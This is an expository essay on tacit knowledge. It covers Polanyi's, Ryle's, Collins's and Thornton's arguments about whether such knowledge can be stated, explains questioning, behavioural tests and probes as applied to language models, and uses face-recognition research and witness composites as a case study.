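# Tacit knowledge and whether questioning can elicit it

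## What tacit knowledge is and three ways to measure what a system knows

Tacit knowledge guides what its holder does, but the holder does not or cannot put it into words. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. A radiologist sees a tumour in an X-ray where a first-year student sees patches of light and dark. The term comes from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a physical chemist born in Budapest. According to Smith's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (2003), he left Germany for Britain when Hitler came to power, taught chemistry at Manchester, and in 1948 exchanged his chair there for one in social sciences.

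In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi started from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a familiar face among a thousand, but usually can't tell how we do it. He concluded that most of this knowledge "cannot be put into words". That conclusion needs further support, because a woman's inability to say how she recognises her brother doesn't show that nobody could describe what she knows.

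### Propositions, knowing that and knowing how

A proposition is a claim that can be true or false and that a declarative sentence can express, such as that Turin is in Italy. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that its holder has stated in propositions, whether aloud, on paper or silently. Philosophers call knowledge of facts "knowing that" and contrast it with "knowing how", such as knowing how to swim or play the piano. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* also lists acquaintance, the way we know our mothers and our pets. Gilbert Ryle, who made the contrast between knowing how and knowing that famous in 1949, took the former to be an ability. As Stanley and Williamson describe his view in *Knowing How* (2001), an ability is a complex of dispositions, whereas knowing that is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. They themselves think that knowing how is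 a kind of knowing that, and philosophers still argue about it.

The distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge does not match the one between knowing how and knowing that. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because she knows that this opens the door, even though she never formulates the proposition. *Tacit Knowing* (Malik, 2021) gives the similar example that people were careful at great heights long before anyone had formulated a law of gravity. Knowing how can also be explicit, since people learn how to do things from manuals and some of them could recite the instructions. Knowing a face seems to involve acquaintance with a person, an ability to pick him out, and perhaps some facts about his features.

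Skilled people often cannot explain what they do, but their skill may still contain propositional knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who conclude otherwise from this inability seem to confuse knowing how to perform a task with knowing how to explain the way one performs it. A champion swimmer who explains badly may lack only the skill of explaining.

### Three readings of "cannot tell"

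Someone who knows more than she tells may not have stated the rest because nobody asked or because it seemed too obvious to mention. The person at the door, for example, could describe what she did with the knob if someone pressed her. Someone may also be unable to state what she knows, although somebody else could state it. Finally, some knowledge may be impossible for anyone to state, however long they studied the person who has it.

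Malik adopts a "weak" and a "strong" concept of tacit knowing from the educational researcher Georg Hans Neuweg to separate the two cases of inability. The weak concept covers the cyclist, who obeys physical rules she has never heard of but that a physicist can write down after analysing her riding. On the strong concept, no one can translate the knowledge into propositions under any circumstances. Malik counts Polanyi among those who hold this concept.

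The sociologist Harry Collins also thinks that Polanyi's term covers too much. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he divides it into relational tacit knowledge (things we could describe with enough effort), somatic tacit knowledge (things our bodies do that we cannot describe, like balancing on a bike) and collective tacit knowledge (things people pick up by living in a society). Collins sorts by what keeps the knowledge from being stated, whereas Malik and Neuweg sort by who could state it, so the two schemes only partly match. Relational tacit knowledge, though, is largely the unstated kind, and in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins calls the idea of relational tacit knowledge the key to separating his three kinds.

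Writers on tacit knowledge often support the strongest reading of the term with evidence for the mildest. *Tacit knowledge*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, begins with skilled performers who don't express their knowledge as statements or rules. The next sentence says that a basketball guard's representations of the court "can't be codified", though nobody in the example has tried to codify them. A reader replied that we should distinguish what is possible for human minds from what is possible in general, and gave the example of computer vision, which can identify tumours in X-rays with models that are quite explicit, even if they translate badly into ordinary language.

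Each reading needs different evidence. A correct answer to a question is enough to show that the knowledge was merely unstated. To show that the holder cannot state it, a researcher has to ask well, in several ways, and still get nothing usable while the performance stays good. Repeated failures of this kind do not show that nobody can state it, because the physicist might be able to. If the physicist also failed, that would show only that this observer did not manage it with these instruments. The strongest reading therefore needs an argument of principle. Polanyi's concerns what happens to the details of a performance when the performer attends to them.

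Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, acknowledged the difficulty that observers can use motion studies to identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill. He found no contradiction in this, because before the study the performer already knew how to carry out these acts but could not tell what they were. This reasonably defends a claim about what the performer can tell, but not one about what anyone can tell. To defend the broader claim, Polanyi had to add that motion studies always remain incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still discover the knack of coordinating them.

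### The other use of the term

In linguistics and the philosophy of mind, "tacit knowledge" has a second use. Speakers of a language follow rules of grammar that most of them could not state, and Noam Chomsky wrote in 1965 that children have tacit knowledge of linguistic universals, features he thought all human languages share. In this use, a speaker has tacit knowledge of rules if her mind represents them and they shape what she says. Malik reports that the philosopher Thomas Nagel objects to calling this knowledge, because it must be possible, at least in principle, to bring a known rule to the speaker's mind, and Chomsky's universals are too abstract for her to recognise as hers. Nagel prefers to speak of innate capacities that enable a child to acquire knowledge of a language.

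Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies this second use to language models, using a definition by the philosopher Martin Davies. Davies placed tacit knowledge between two extremes. At one, which Budding calls explicit knowledge, a system stores the rule as a database entry and looks it up. At the other, the system merely conforms to the rule, meaning that its outputs match those the rule would give. Conformity is a weak requirement, since a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and to the rule that slitted pupils do. For tacit knowledge, Davies also requires a single mechanism inside the system that operates in all the cases the rule covers. If a network handles every sentence about the whereabouts of the Eiffel Tower through one such mechanism, it can have tacit knowledge of where the tower is. If it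 has memorised each sentence separately, it has no such knowledge, even if its outputs are identical.

Knowledge can be tacit in one of these senses without being tacit in the other. A language model that has tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris may well say so when asked, and then the knowledge would not be tacit in Polanyi's sense. The two senses come closer in Budding's distinction between two ways a structure inside a network can be tacit. An observer may need special tools and much interpretation to work out what the structure represents, or it may be impossible even in principle to describe what it represents. Budding adds that which of these applies depends partly on the concepts available to the observer, since a structure that can't be described in everyday words may still be describable in a technical vocabulary. The same caution applies to recognizing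 faces and riding bicycles. Saying that nobody can state such knowledge always means that nobody can state it in some particular language, and someone may extend that language.

### Asking, watching and recording

Suppose a woman knows her old schoolteacher's face and a researcher wants to find out what she knows. The researcher can use elicitation by questioning, which means asking her to describe the face and treating her answers as statements of what she knows. She may say that he has a long chin and grey eyes. Polanyi remarked that such a description usually fits millions of other people, though we could tell the man apart from all of them at a glance. Better questions draw out more. Polanyi reported that the British police used a file of 550 facial characteristics on slides, from which a witness chose the closest eyes, lips and chin, but even then the assembled picture was only one clue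 among others. Answers can also be false. Polanyi noted that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how he keeps his balance and still go on cycling. So a researcher cannot tell from a sparse answer whether someone lacks the knowledge or only the words for it, and a fluent answer may be made up.

The researcher can instead show her a line-up. This is a behavioural measure, which infers knowledge from performance or choices on a task without asking for a description. If the teacher is one of eight men, someone who is guessing picks him one time in eight, and would get three line-ups right only once in 512 attempts. Three correct choices are therefore fairly good evidence that she knows the face. They don't show what she went by, which might be his ears, his stoop or his jacket. To find out, the researcher has to change the task, for instance by giving all the men the same jacket. One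 failed test is weak evidence that she doesn't know the face, because the result can depend on how the researcher presents it. Polanyi recalled that the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognised him only when he saw a film of Gold walking about.

Finally, the researcher can record her brain activity while she looks at photographs of the teacher and of strangers, and fit a statistical classifier that predicts from the recording whether she was looking at the teacher or a stranger. She doesn't have to say or choose anything. If the classifier also predicts well for photographs left out of the fitting, the recordings carry information that separates the teacher from the strangers. But this doesn't show that she knows the teacher. The nerve signals that leave the eye differ between photographs of any two men, so a classifier could succeed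 on those signals even if she knew neither of them.

These measures can disagree, which is called a dissociation. Polanyi described an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when questioned they identified the wrong ones. Polanyi took experiments of this kind as proof that people know particulars they cannot specify. He also noted that people could readily observe the particulars once someone had identified them. Others could therefore state what the subjects could not tell at the time of the test, and the subjects could learn to notice it.

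### What a language model is

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single letters or punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability that this token comes next. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. To write a passage, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again for the next token.

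The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. For example, if a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.8 given the first, the answer has a probability of 0.4. A researcher can compute this probability for any answer, including one the model never writes.

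The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers recomputes these lists in turn to produce the prediction. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers further process the list at each position. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes, stay fixed after training. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the predictions fit real text better. Developers then usually train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers never write a rule or a fact into the model as a line that an observer could look up.

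A user gets only text from a language model, so the difference between questioning it and observing its behaviour lies in how a researcher treats the text. A researcher may ask a model whether it tends to take risks and treat the reply as a self-report, an answer in which a person or model describes its own states, dispositions or way of working. The researcher may instead offer the model a series of bets and count how often it chooses the risky option, which is a behavioural measure even though the choices are also text.

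A probe is a classifier like the one used on the brain recordings, applied to a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether those activations distinguish true statements from false ones. The researcher runs the model on many statements of both kinds and saves the activation *h* at one layer each time. The researcher then fits a list of numbers *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w · h + b* (multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results, then add *b*) is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Finally, the researcher tests whether the score also sorts statements that weren't used in the fitting. One can picture *w* as a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe as a measurement of how far an activation lies along it.

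A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, just as the classifier could with signals from the eye. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by intervening. They change an activation while the model is processing an input, for instance by adding a multiple of *w* to it, and check whether the output changes. Budding describes such a study by Meng and colleagues (2022). They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer completed a factual sentence correctly, then restored them bit by bit until it gave the right answer again. Activations in the MLP layers were especially important. The researchers then altered the weights of a middle MLP layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to differently worded prompts about the tower. If the model had memorised each wording separately, changing one should not have affected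 the others. Budding treats the result as preliminary evidence that at least some language models have the kind of common mechanism Davies asked for.

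## Arguments over whether some knowledge cannot be stated

Polanyi's argument that some knowledge cannot be put into words starts from how attention works. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the example of looking at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper while moving the finger back and forth. The finger seems to swell as it comes closer. Without the paper it seems to stay the same size, because we also rely on the things around it that we see from the corner of the eye. We pay no attention to those things, but they affect how the finger looks.

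Polanyi called our awareness of the finger focal and our awareness of its surroundings subsidiary. He said that we attend from the subsidiary things to the focal one. A blind man attends from the jerks of the stick against his palm to the kerb at its tip. We attend from a man's features to his face, and a cyclist attends from many small muscular movements to staying upright. We can usually say what we are attending to, but may be unable to identify what we are attending from. According to Polanyi, this is why we can know a face without being able to tell how.

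How much this proves depends on which clues we rely on. We could look directly at the things around the finger, so our knowledge of them is merely unstated. But we cannot experience other clues, such as the contractions of our eye muscles, in themselves. In his 1962 paper Polanyi cited an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel. He called knowledge of this sort "unspecifiable in a stronger sense". The subjects couldn't state what they were doing, but the experimenters could, because they recorded the electrical currents in the muscle and amplified them a million times.

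Polanyi also thought that we cannot attend to something and from it at the same time. If we say the word "table" twenty times while attending to our lips and tongue, the word loses its meaning. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself. This conflict limits what skilled people can state while performing, so we have good reason to expect poor answers if we question them then. But the pianist can still study a recording afterwards, and his teacher can watch his fingers while he plays. Polanyi granted that analysing a face into its features deepens our understanding of it, provided that we then put the features back together.

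### Rules and the skill of applying them

Polanyi's best-known example is a formula for riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side steers into a curve on that side. If she is tipping at an angle *α* and moving at speed *v*, the radius *r* of the curve should be proportional to *v²/α*. This follows from elementary mechanics, because riding in a curve produces a sideways acceleration of *v²/r*, and to hold the bicycle at a small angle *α* this has to equal roughly *gα*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. So *r = v²/(gα)*. At 5 metres per second and a tilt of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the radius should be about 25 metres, and at twice the tilt about 13 metres.

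Cyclists don't calculate how to balance, and a beginner who memorises the formula for it will still fall off. Polanyi concluded that such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly", and he thought this was true of everything we can state. Someone who has learned a driving manual by heart without having seen a car still has to find out which lever the manual describes and how hard to press the pedal. Since explicit knowledge always depends on someone understanding and applying it, he wrote, "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

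The bicycle formula is odd evidence for knowledge that nobody can state, since it states fairly well how a bicycle stays up. It shows that a person can have either the statement or the skill without the other. The more general claim, that applying any statement takes some unstated skill, does concern everyone, including physicists. But it doesn't follow that there is some skill that no statement can describe. Every definition in a dictionary uses words that it doesn't define, yet the dictionary may have an entry for each of them. Polanyi could fairly reply that a dictionary is useless to someone who knows no words. That supports the view that we can't make all our knowledge explicit at once, which is weaker than the view that some particular piece of it must always stay tacit. The philosopher Tim Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, finds the same ambiguity in Polanyi's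 opening claim that we know more than we can tell. The claim could mean that we can't put everything into words at once, or that some elements are themselves ineffable.

Polanyi also argued from teaching. Suppose a botany teacher points at a specimen and names it. The pupil has to work out for himself which features matter, and if he succeeds, he has discovered something the teacher could not tell him and that he will be unable to tell his own pupils. This argument comes closest to supporting the strongest reading, because it concerns what the teacher cannot convey even with her best use of words and examples together. But it assumes that she knows something more than she can express by pointing.

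### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle reached a similar view about rules through a different argument. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), an address he gave in November 1945, he attacked the idea that doing something intelligently means considering a proposition about how to do it and then acting on it. He called this idea the intellectualist legend, and attacked it again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Philosophers disagree about how best to reconstruct his argument, but one version runs as follows.

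1. Suppose that a person acts intelligently only if she first considers, intelligently, a proposition about how to act.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something she does, and she can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So before she can consider the proposition intelligently, she must consider another one about how to consider it, and before that another, without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of considerations before acting.
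5. People do sometimes act intelligently.
6. Therefore the supposition in line 1 is false.

Ryle compared this to borrowing money. No one could borrow money if no one had any, and no act could be intelligent if its intelligence always had to come from an earlier intelligent act.

Ryle also described a good chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he knows. The opponent memorises them all but still plays stupidly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. In another example, which Ryle took from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the proposition that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still can't see that the conclusion follows. More propositions won't help him, because he lacks the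 ability to infer one proposition from others.

Hertzberg (2023) argues in *Acting Automatically* that people must be able to use at least some skills without instructions to guide them. To use an instruction manual, for example, a person must already know what a screw and a screwdriver are and how to use them. If people needed instructions for following instructions, they could never begin.

In the same address, however, Ryle wrote that it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He thought that logicians do extract a formula from the good reasoning of people who have never heard of logic, but that the formula isn't what made those people good at reasoning. He also accused philosophers of a "shuffle" when they say that a strong but untheoretical chess player knows the maxims "implicitly". In his view the player's knowledge consists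 in how he plays, and we gain nothing by crediting him with unspoken propositions. So Ryle supports neither the view that tacit knowledge is beyond words nor the view that it consists of sentences the holder hasn't yet said.

### Knowing how as knowing a proposition

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, replied to the regress in 2001. In their reconstruction, it needs two premises: that anyone who does something uses knowledge of how to do it, and that anyone who uses knowledge of a proposition contemplates that proposition. The first is true only of intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. The second is plausible only if we can contemplate a proposition without intending to, since people open doors without formulating any thought about doorknobs. If contemplation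 needn't be intentional, we don't need to know how to do it, and the regress stops after one step.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later attempt to revive Ryle's regress argument. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot has done something intelligent, though remembering isn't an intentional action. The regress returns if know-how must guide every intelligent performance and know-how is knowledge of a proposition, which we can apply intelligently or stupidly. Intellectualists can answer that remembering may be evidence of know-how without being guided by it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This answer is more convincing for the driver than for Ryle's chess player, whose trouble is that the right maxim doesn't guide him at the right moment.

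Even so, the regress argument applies to fewer views than it first seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that Ryle was denying that intelligence requires special internal acts of considering propositions, and that his argument can't simply be reused against the view that intelligence requires a mental state of grasping them. Such a state might guide a swimmer directly, without her first having to do anything with it.

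Stanley and Williamson argue that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for oneself to swim. An obvious objection is that an instructor could point at someone in the pool and tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." If she is right and he believes her, he now knows of a way to swim that it is a way for him to swim, but he still cannot swim.

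To deal with such cases, intellectualists appeal to modes of presentation, the different ways in which a person can grasp the same thing. A man watching security footage in a shop might see someone drop a wallet and think, "That man has lost his wallet", without realising that he is that man. He knows something about himself, but he doesn't check his pocket, because he doesn't think of the man in the footage as himself. Similarly, the beginner thinks of the way of swimming as something he can see. To know how to swim, he would have to grasp it under a practical mode of presentation, the way someone thinks of a movement when she can carry it out.

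Stanley later tried to manage without practical modes of presentation. He suggested that perhaps the beginner knows only that he could swim that way after training, not that he could do it in his present physical state. The encyclopedia reports a counterexample from the philosopher Ephraim Glick. Mary, a skilled swimmer, forgets how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before, and someone truthfully tells her that she can swim that way right now, but she would still drown. Intellectualists therefore seem to need practical modes of presentation.

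The appeal to a "practical mode of presentation" brings back much of what Polanyi thought words could not convey. The beginner and the champion know the same proposition about the same way of swimming. The instructor's sentence was enough to pass on that proposition, but not the champion's way of grasping it, which the beginner needs in order to swim. Critics suspect that a practical mode of presentation is just know-how under another name. Even if they are wrong, a researcher who questions the champion gains little from learning that her knowledge is propositional, because she may state the proposition perfectly ("this is how I do it") and leave out everything the researcher wanted to know.

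The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has made the notion of practical modes of presentation more specific by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task into operations that a particular machine can already carry out, and combines them in ways the machine can also carry out. On this model, the champion's grasp of swimming consists of instructions whose smallest steps her body can carry out. If so, somebody could in principle write the instructions down, though reading them would help only a person who could already perform each step. Practical knowledge would then be possible to state but hard to pass on in words.

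Whether skill has this form is less clear. A reviewer of Stanley's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what someone has to know to push a doorbell with a finger already touching it. There seems to be no further method to know about. Complicated activities raise the opposite difficulty. A baseball outfielder has to track the ball against sun and wind, time his run, and sometimes dive, correcting himself continuously. Capturing this in propositions would seem to require a vast number of them, each covering what to do in one kind of situation, and the reviewer doubts that even these would settle what he does next. "Experience teaches, but it doesn't yield an algorithm for action", the reviewer writes. This is a reasonable doubt about intellectualism, but it does not prove that no algorithm could describe the outfielder.

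### "Like this"

Thornton, who has defended his view of tacit knowledge with Neil Gascoigne, thinks the whole discussion faces a dilemma. If nobody can say what a person knows, it is hard to see what makes it knowledge, but if somebody can, it is hard to see what makes it tacit. He illustrates the first problem with Collins's research on a new kind of laser in the 1970s. Scientists who copied existing designs built in a short top lead. The laser worked because the lead was short, but at that stage none of them knew that its length mattered. They copied the right length, but it seems wrong to say that they knew about it, even tacitly.

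In *Tacit knowledge and practical and recognitional clinical skills* (2011), a draft chapter for a clinical book, Thornton widens what counts as saying to include words used while pointing or demonstrating. He discusses Polanyi's example of a man who can pick out his own macintosh among twenty but doesn't know how he does it. Thornton finds this ignorance implausible, because the man could say that he recognises the coat by how it looks here, where the sleeve meets the shoulder, or by the shape of this lapel. He might be unable to describe the lapel once the coat is out of sight, but with the coat in front of him he can express what he knows by pointing. Likewise, a cyclist can show a pupil how to pedal, like this, and how to brake gradually, like this.

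Such sentences contain demonstratives, words such as "this" and "here" whose reference depends on what the speaker is pointing at. "The pedalling should go like this" is a declarative sentence that is true or false on a given occasion, so it expresses a proposition. Thornton still calls the knowledge tacit, because people cannot put it into words when the coat or the bicycle is absent.

Polanyi would answer that the gap lies in the pointing itself, since the pupil has to guess what "like this" refers to. Thornton, in his later paper, quotes Wittgenstein's reply to a similar worry: "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." If the teacher has no better explanation herself, she isn't keeping anything back, and a pupil's misunderstanding doesn't show that she left something unsaid. This seems right about the colour of a lapel, but it works less well for clues that the holder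 can't experience. The woman who knows her old schoolteacher can point at his photograph and say that he looks like this, but if her judgement rests partly on proportions she has never noticed, her pointing includes them without singling them out, so we learn which face she knows but not how she recognises it.

Demonstratives such as "him" also blur the line between asking and testing. When a witness points at the fourth man in a line-up and says "him", she expresses a proposition and also makes a correct choice, as she would in a test. A researcher who later reads only the transcript cannot tell which man she meant.

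### Collins's three kinds

Collins's relational, somatic and collective kinds of tacit knowledge differ in how hard they are to write down. Relational knowledge stays tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins puts it. People keep secrets, or it doesn't occur to them that someone else needs to be told. Much of what the laser builders had to learn by visiting each other's laboratories was relational. Somatic knowledge is harder to write down. A skilled typist slows down when she consciously follows the rules she first learned, while a machine could follow them at full speed. Collective knowledge is the hardest. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins denies that it can judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people in a given place accept.

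Collins thinks that relational and somatic knowledge are explicable in principle. He thinks collective knowledge is not, "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that some genius may find a scientific explanation of social life tomorrow. By his own account, then, none of his three kinds is a settled case of knowledge that nobody could ever state. Other people have taken him to be claiming more. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, a review by a doctor, credits him with a convincing argument that we can never make collective knowledge wholly explicit, even with supercomputers and armies of researchers. Henry's example is a chart for diagnosing a rash. The chart assumes that the patient found the rash troublesome enough to see a doctor, which varies between cultures, and that the doctor can tell a rash from a bruise or a burn. Someone could add a page on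 telling rashes from bruises, but the doctor would then need to know how to apply that page. This is the regress of rules again, and it shows that some skill always remains in the background, but not that any particular skill must.

Thornton's objection concerns the two kinds that Collins calls explicable. Collins says we can make something explicit in four ways: by elaborating on it, transforming it, building a machine that does it, or explaining it scientifically. In a magazine article, he pointed out that a robot with fast enough reactions might balance a bicycle by using Polanyi's formula, and concluded that this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton finds it strange that a robot in a laboratory could change the character of what a cyclist in the street knows. He compares a skilled typist, who knows without looking where the keys are, with a beginner who has to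 search for each letter and a machine that types from a scanned page. All three may produce the same text, but plausibly the typist's knowledge is tacit, the beginner's is explicit, and the machine has none. We lose these differences if we look only at the process of typing. Thornton concludes that Collins explains what people know how to do, but not how they know it.

Collins anticipated some of this when he replied to other reviewers. He wrote that building a machine makes something explicit, because nobody would build one without being able to use it or interpret what it does. He also regards knowledge as a kind of "stuff" that gets passed around, yet holds that only humans know anything. He admitted that something there is "not quite squared-away".

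The objection matters for the claim that a physicist can state what the cyclist knows but can't state herself. A falling stone also obeys laws that a physicist can write down, but it knows nothing. For the formula to state what the cyclist knows, and not just how her bicycle moves, something in her has to register tilt and speed and adjust her steering accordingly. One could investigate this by recording how the handlebars move as the bicycle tips. She might follow a cruder rule that only keeps her near the right curve, in which case the formula would correctly explain cycling but misdescribe her knowledge. Before we can say that an observer has stated what someone else knows, we need evidence that the statement describes what guides that person.

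### A face-recognition network with its weights in print

Suppose a face-recognition network has learned to recognize the woman's old schoolteacher. Given a photograph, it computes a list of several hundred numbers. A program compares this list with one stored from an earlier photograph of the teacher and reports a match if the two are close enough. The developer prints the network's 50 million weights on 50,000 pages, along with the program and the stored list. The printout contains everything that affects the network's answers. Has the developer stated what the network knows?

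The simplest reason to say yes is that the pages determine everything the network would do. Given any photograph, a reader could work out the network's answer by hand, by multiplying and adding. Ryle's stupid chess player failed because he had to judge for himself where the maxims applied. The pages leave the reader nothing to decide and require only arithmetic. Polanyi claimed that no mathematical expression covers the shape of a lion. The printed calculation is a mathematical expression that distinguishes one man's face from others, though it will make some mistakes, as people do.

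Polanyi would answer that the reader is looking at the wrong thing. He imagined a physiologist who has mapped everything that happens in the eyes and brain of a man looking at something. The physiologist does not see what the man sees, because he attends to the nerve processes, while the man attends from them to the object. Similarly, the reader attends to 50 million numbers and sees no face in them. If one photograph requires a billion multiplications and each takes her ten seconds, she will need more than 300 years to reach the answer "yes", and she still won't have recognised anybody.

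This shows that the pages don't give her the network's ability, just as the formula for cycling doesn't give anyone the ability to ride. Whether the pages state the network's knowledge is a separate question, and Polanyi had already considered a similar one about a surgeon. He imagined a map of the body made from a thousand thin slices. According to the 2011 draft, he held that someone who knew the slices would have data that fully determine where the organs lie, but still wouldn't know how the organs are arranged. Thornton objects that if the slices, together with their order and spacing, determine the arrangement, we have no reason to deny that they express what the surgeon knows. Someone might argue in the same way that the printed weights express the network's knowledge.

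But the slices describe organs, whereas a sentence such as "weight 4,017 is 0.031" describes a network, not the teacher. If the developer had trained the network so badly that it mistook the school caretaker for the teacher, every sentence in the 50,000 pages would still be true, yet a statement of what someone knows about a face should be false if she has the face wrong. Likewise, I could describe every neuron in a Polish speaker's brain without stating anything she believes.

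The best reply is to rewrite the pages as a single claim about the teacher: a photograph shows this man if and only if a specific calculation on its pixels gives a distance below a certain value. The claim would include the whole calculation, with every weight. It would be very long, but it would still be a declarative sentence about the teacher, and a photograph of the caretaker that passed the test would make it false. Somebody can therefore state, in arithmetic, the rule by which this network tells the teacher from other people, so the network's ability is not knowledge that nobody can state.

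The views above disagree about what the printout achieves. An intellectualist can say that the reader now knows that a certain calculation is a way to identify the teacher. She lacks the practical mode of presentation that would let her do it at a glance, while the computer, in Pavese's terms, can execute every step. Collins lists neural networks with cats, paint sprayers and sieves as mechanisms, and thinks we shouldn't use the term "tacit knowledge" for any of them. To him, the printout makes explicit a process that had no knower. Thornton would agree that we have described only a process, and would add that the woman's knowledge of her teacher is as tacit as it was before the printout.

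Thornton is surely right on that last point. The long sentence may describe nothing that goes on in her, even if she and the network agree about every photograph. It is also useless for most of what we want from a description, since it doesn't mention a chin or an eye and wouldn't help anyone find the man at a railway station. We can't work out from arguments about rules or attention whether a much shorter sentence, in terms that people understand, would pick him out nearly as well. That depends on how faces differ and on what people who recognise them go by.

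## Face recognition: how much of it can be described

Polanyi thought people can pass on a good deal of what they know about a face if they have the right means. In *The Tacit Dimension*, just after claiming that words cannot capture most of this knowledge, he granted that witnesses can produce a fairly good likeness by picking features from a police file of pictures.

He then added two qualifications. The first is that before the witness saw the pictures, she knew more than she could tell. This is true, but it shows only that her knowledge of the features was unstated, since she conveyed it once she had pictures to choose from. The second is that she can use the pictures only because she knows how to match them with what she remembers, and she can't explain how she does that. That is a different piece of knowledge from what the features look like. She can convey the shape of the man's nose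 without knowing how she matched it to a picture.

### Choosing a picture and finding a word

A witness who describes a chin has to recall it, notice what is unusual about it, and find a word that other people will understand as she does. If she chooses from a collection of pictures instead, she only has to notice which one looks right. She can also be more exact, because "a long chin" fits thousands of men, while a photograph shows the length, the width and the cleft. But the people who compiled the collection have already done part of the describing by selecting the pictures, and she can't choose a chin that they left out.

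In *Portraits, Likenesses, Composites?*, the forensic artist Kathryn Smith describes two early systems of this kind. Identikit used drawings of features on transparent strips, and Photofit replaced them with photographs on card. Both had a limited stock of features, and the joins between the pieces stayed visible. Smith reports that in experiments the resulting pictures, known as composites, matched the target's face poorly even when the person making them could see that face throughout. The parts must have been inadequate, or people must be bad at judging them one by one, because neither forgetting nor a lack of words can explain this result.

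Psychologists generally favour the second explanation, because they think we take in a face as a whole. In a blog post also called *Tacit knowledge*, Thornton makes the related point that a man who can pick out his own macintosh may not recognise its detached sleeve. If the same is true of noses, a witness who looks through pictures of a hundred noses is searching for one she never learned to recognise apart from the face.

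### How good descriptions and composites are

In *Neil v. Biggers* (1972), the United States Supreme Court listed the accuracy of a witness's earlier description among five factors that courts may consider when assessing an identification. This makes sense if people who describe a face well also recognise it well. Meissner, Sporer and Susa (2008) tested that assumption with a meta-analysis, which statistically combined many studies where people saw someone, described him and later tried to identify him.

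Across 32 comparisons, the accuracy of a witness's description correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the identification (0.14). If half the witnesses described the man well and half identified him correctly, a correlation of that size would mean that 57% of the good describers identified him, against 43% of the poor ones. The number of correct details in a description was almost unrelated to accurate identification (−0.02), and so was the description's length (−0.04). The number of incorrect details was a slightly better guide (−0.18), so a witness who gets details wrong gives more reason for doubt than one who says little.

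These results show a dissociation between describing a face and recognising it, though the figures probably exaggerate its size. Each witness usually makes only one identification, and a single decision is a poor measure of ability, which lowers every correlation with that measure. The correlations also don't measure how much a description conveys to somebody who has never seen the person described.

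Research on composites comes closer to measuring that. *A Decade of Evolving Composite Techniques* (Frowd, Erickson and colleagues, 2015) combined 23 studies that followed police practice. In each study, some participants looked at a stranger's face, waited, described it to a trained researcher who had not seen it, and built a composite with the researcher's help. Other participants, who knew the person, then tried to name the composite. In total, 432 people built composites and 637 tried to name them, giving 6,464 responses.

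Modern feature systems run on a computer and show each feature inside a complete face. Other people correctly name about 20% of the composites made with these systems within a few hours of seeing the face. After one or two days, the usual minimum delay in police work, the figure falls to about 5%. These rates understate what the builders know, since someone whose composite nobody can name might still easily pick the person out of a line-up. A composite succeeds only if the builder remembers the face, the system can reproduce it, and somebody else recognises the result and thinks of a name.

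Whole-face systems let a witness build a likeness by choosing among complete faces, without having to select or describe separate features. In EvoFIT, which Frowd developed, the witness looks at a screen of artificial faces and selects those most like the man she saw. The program stores each face as a list of numbers. It mixes the lists of the selected faces, changes a few numbers at random and displays a new generation, from which she selects again. Sliders then let her make the face look older, healthier or more honest.

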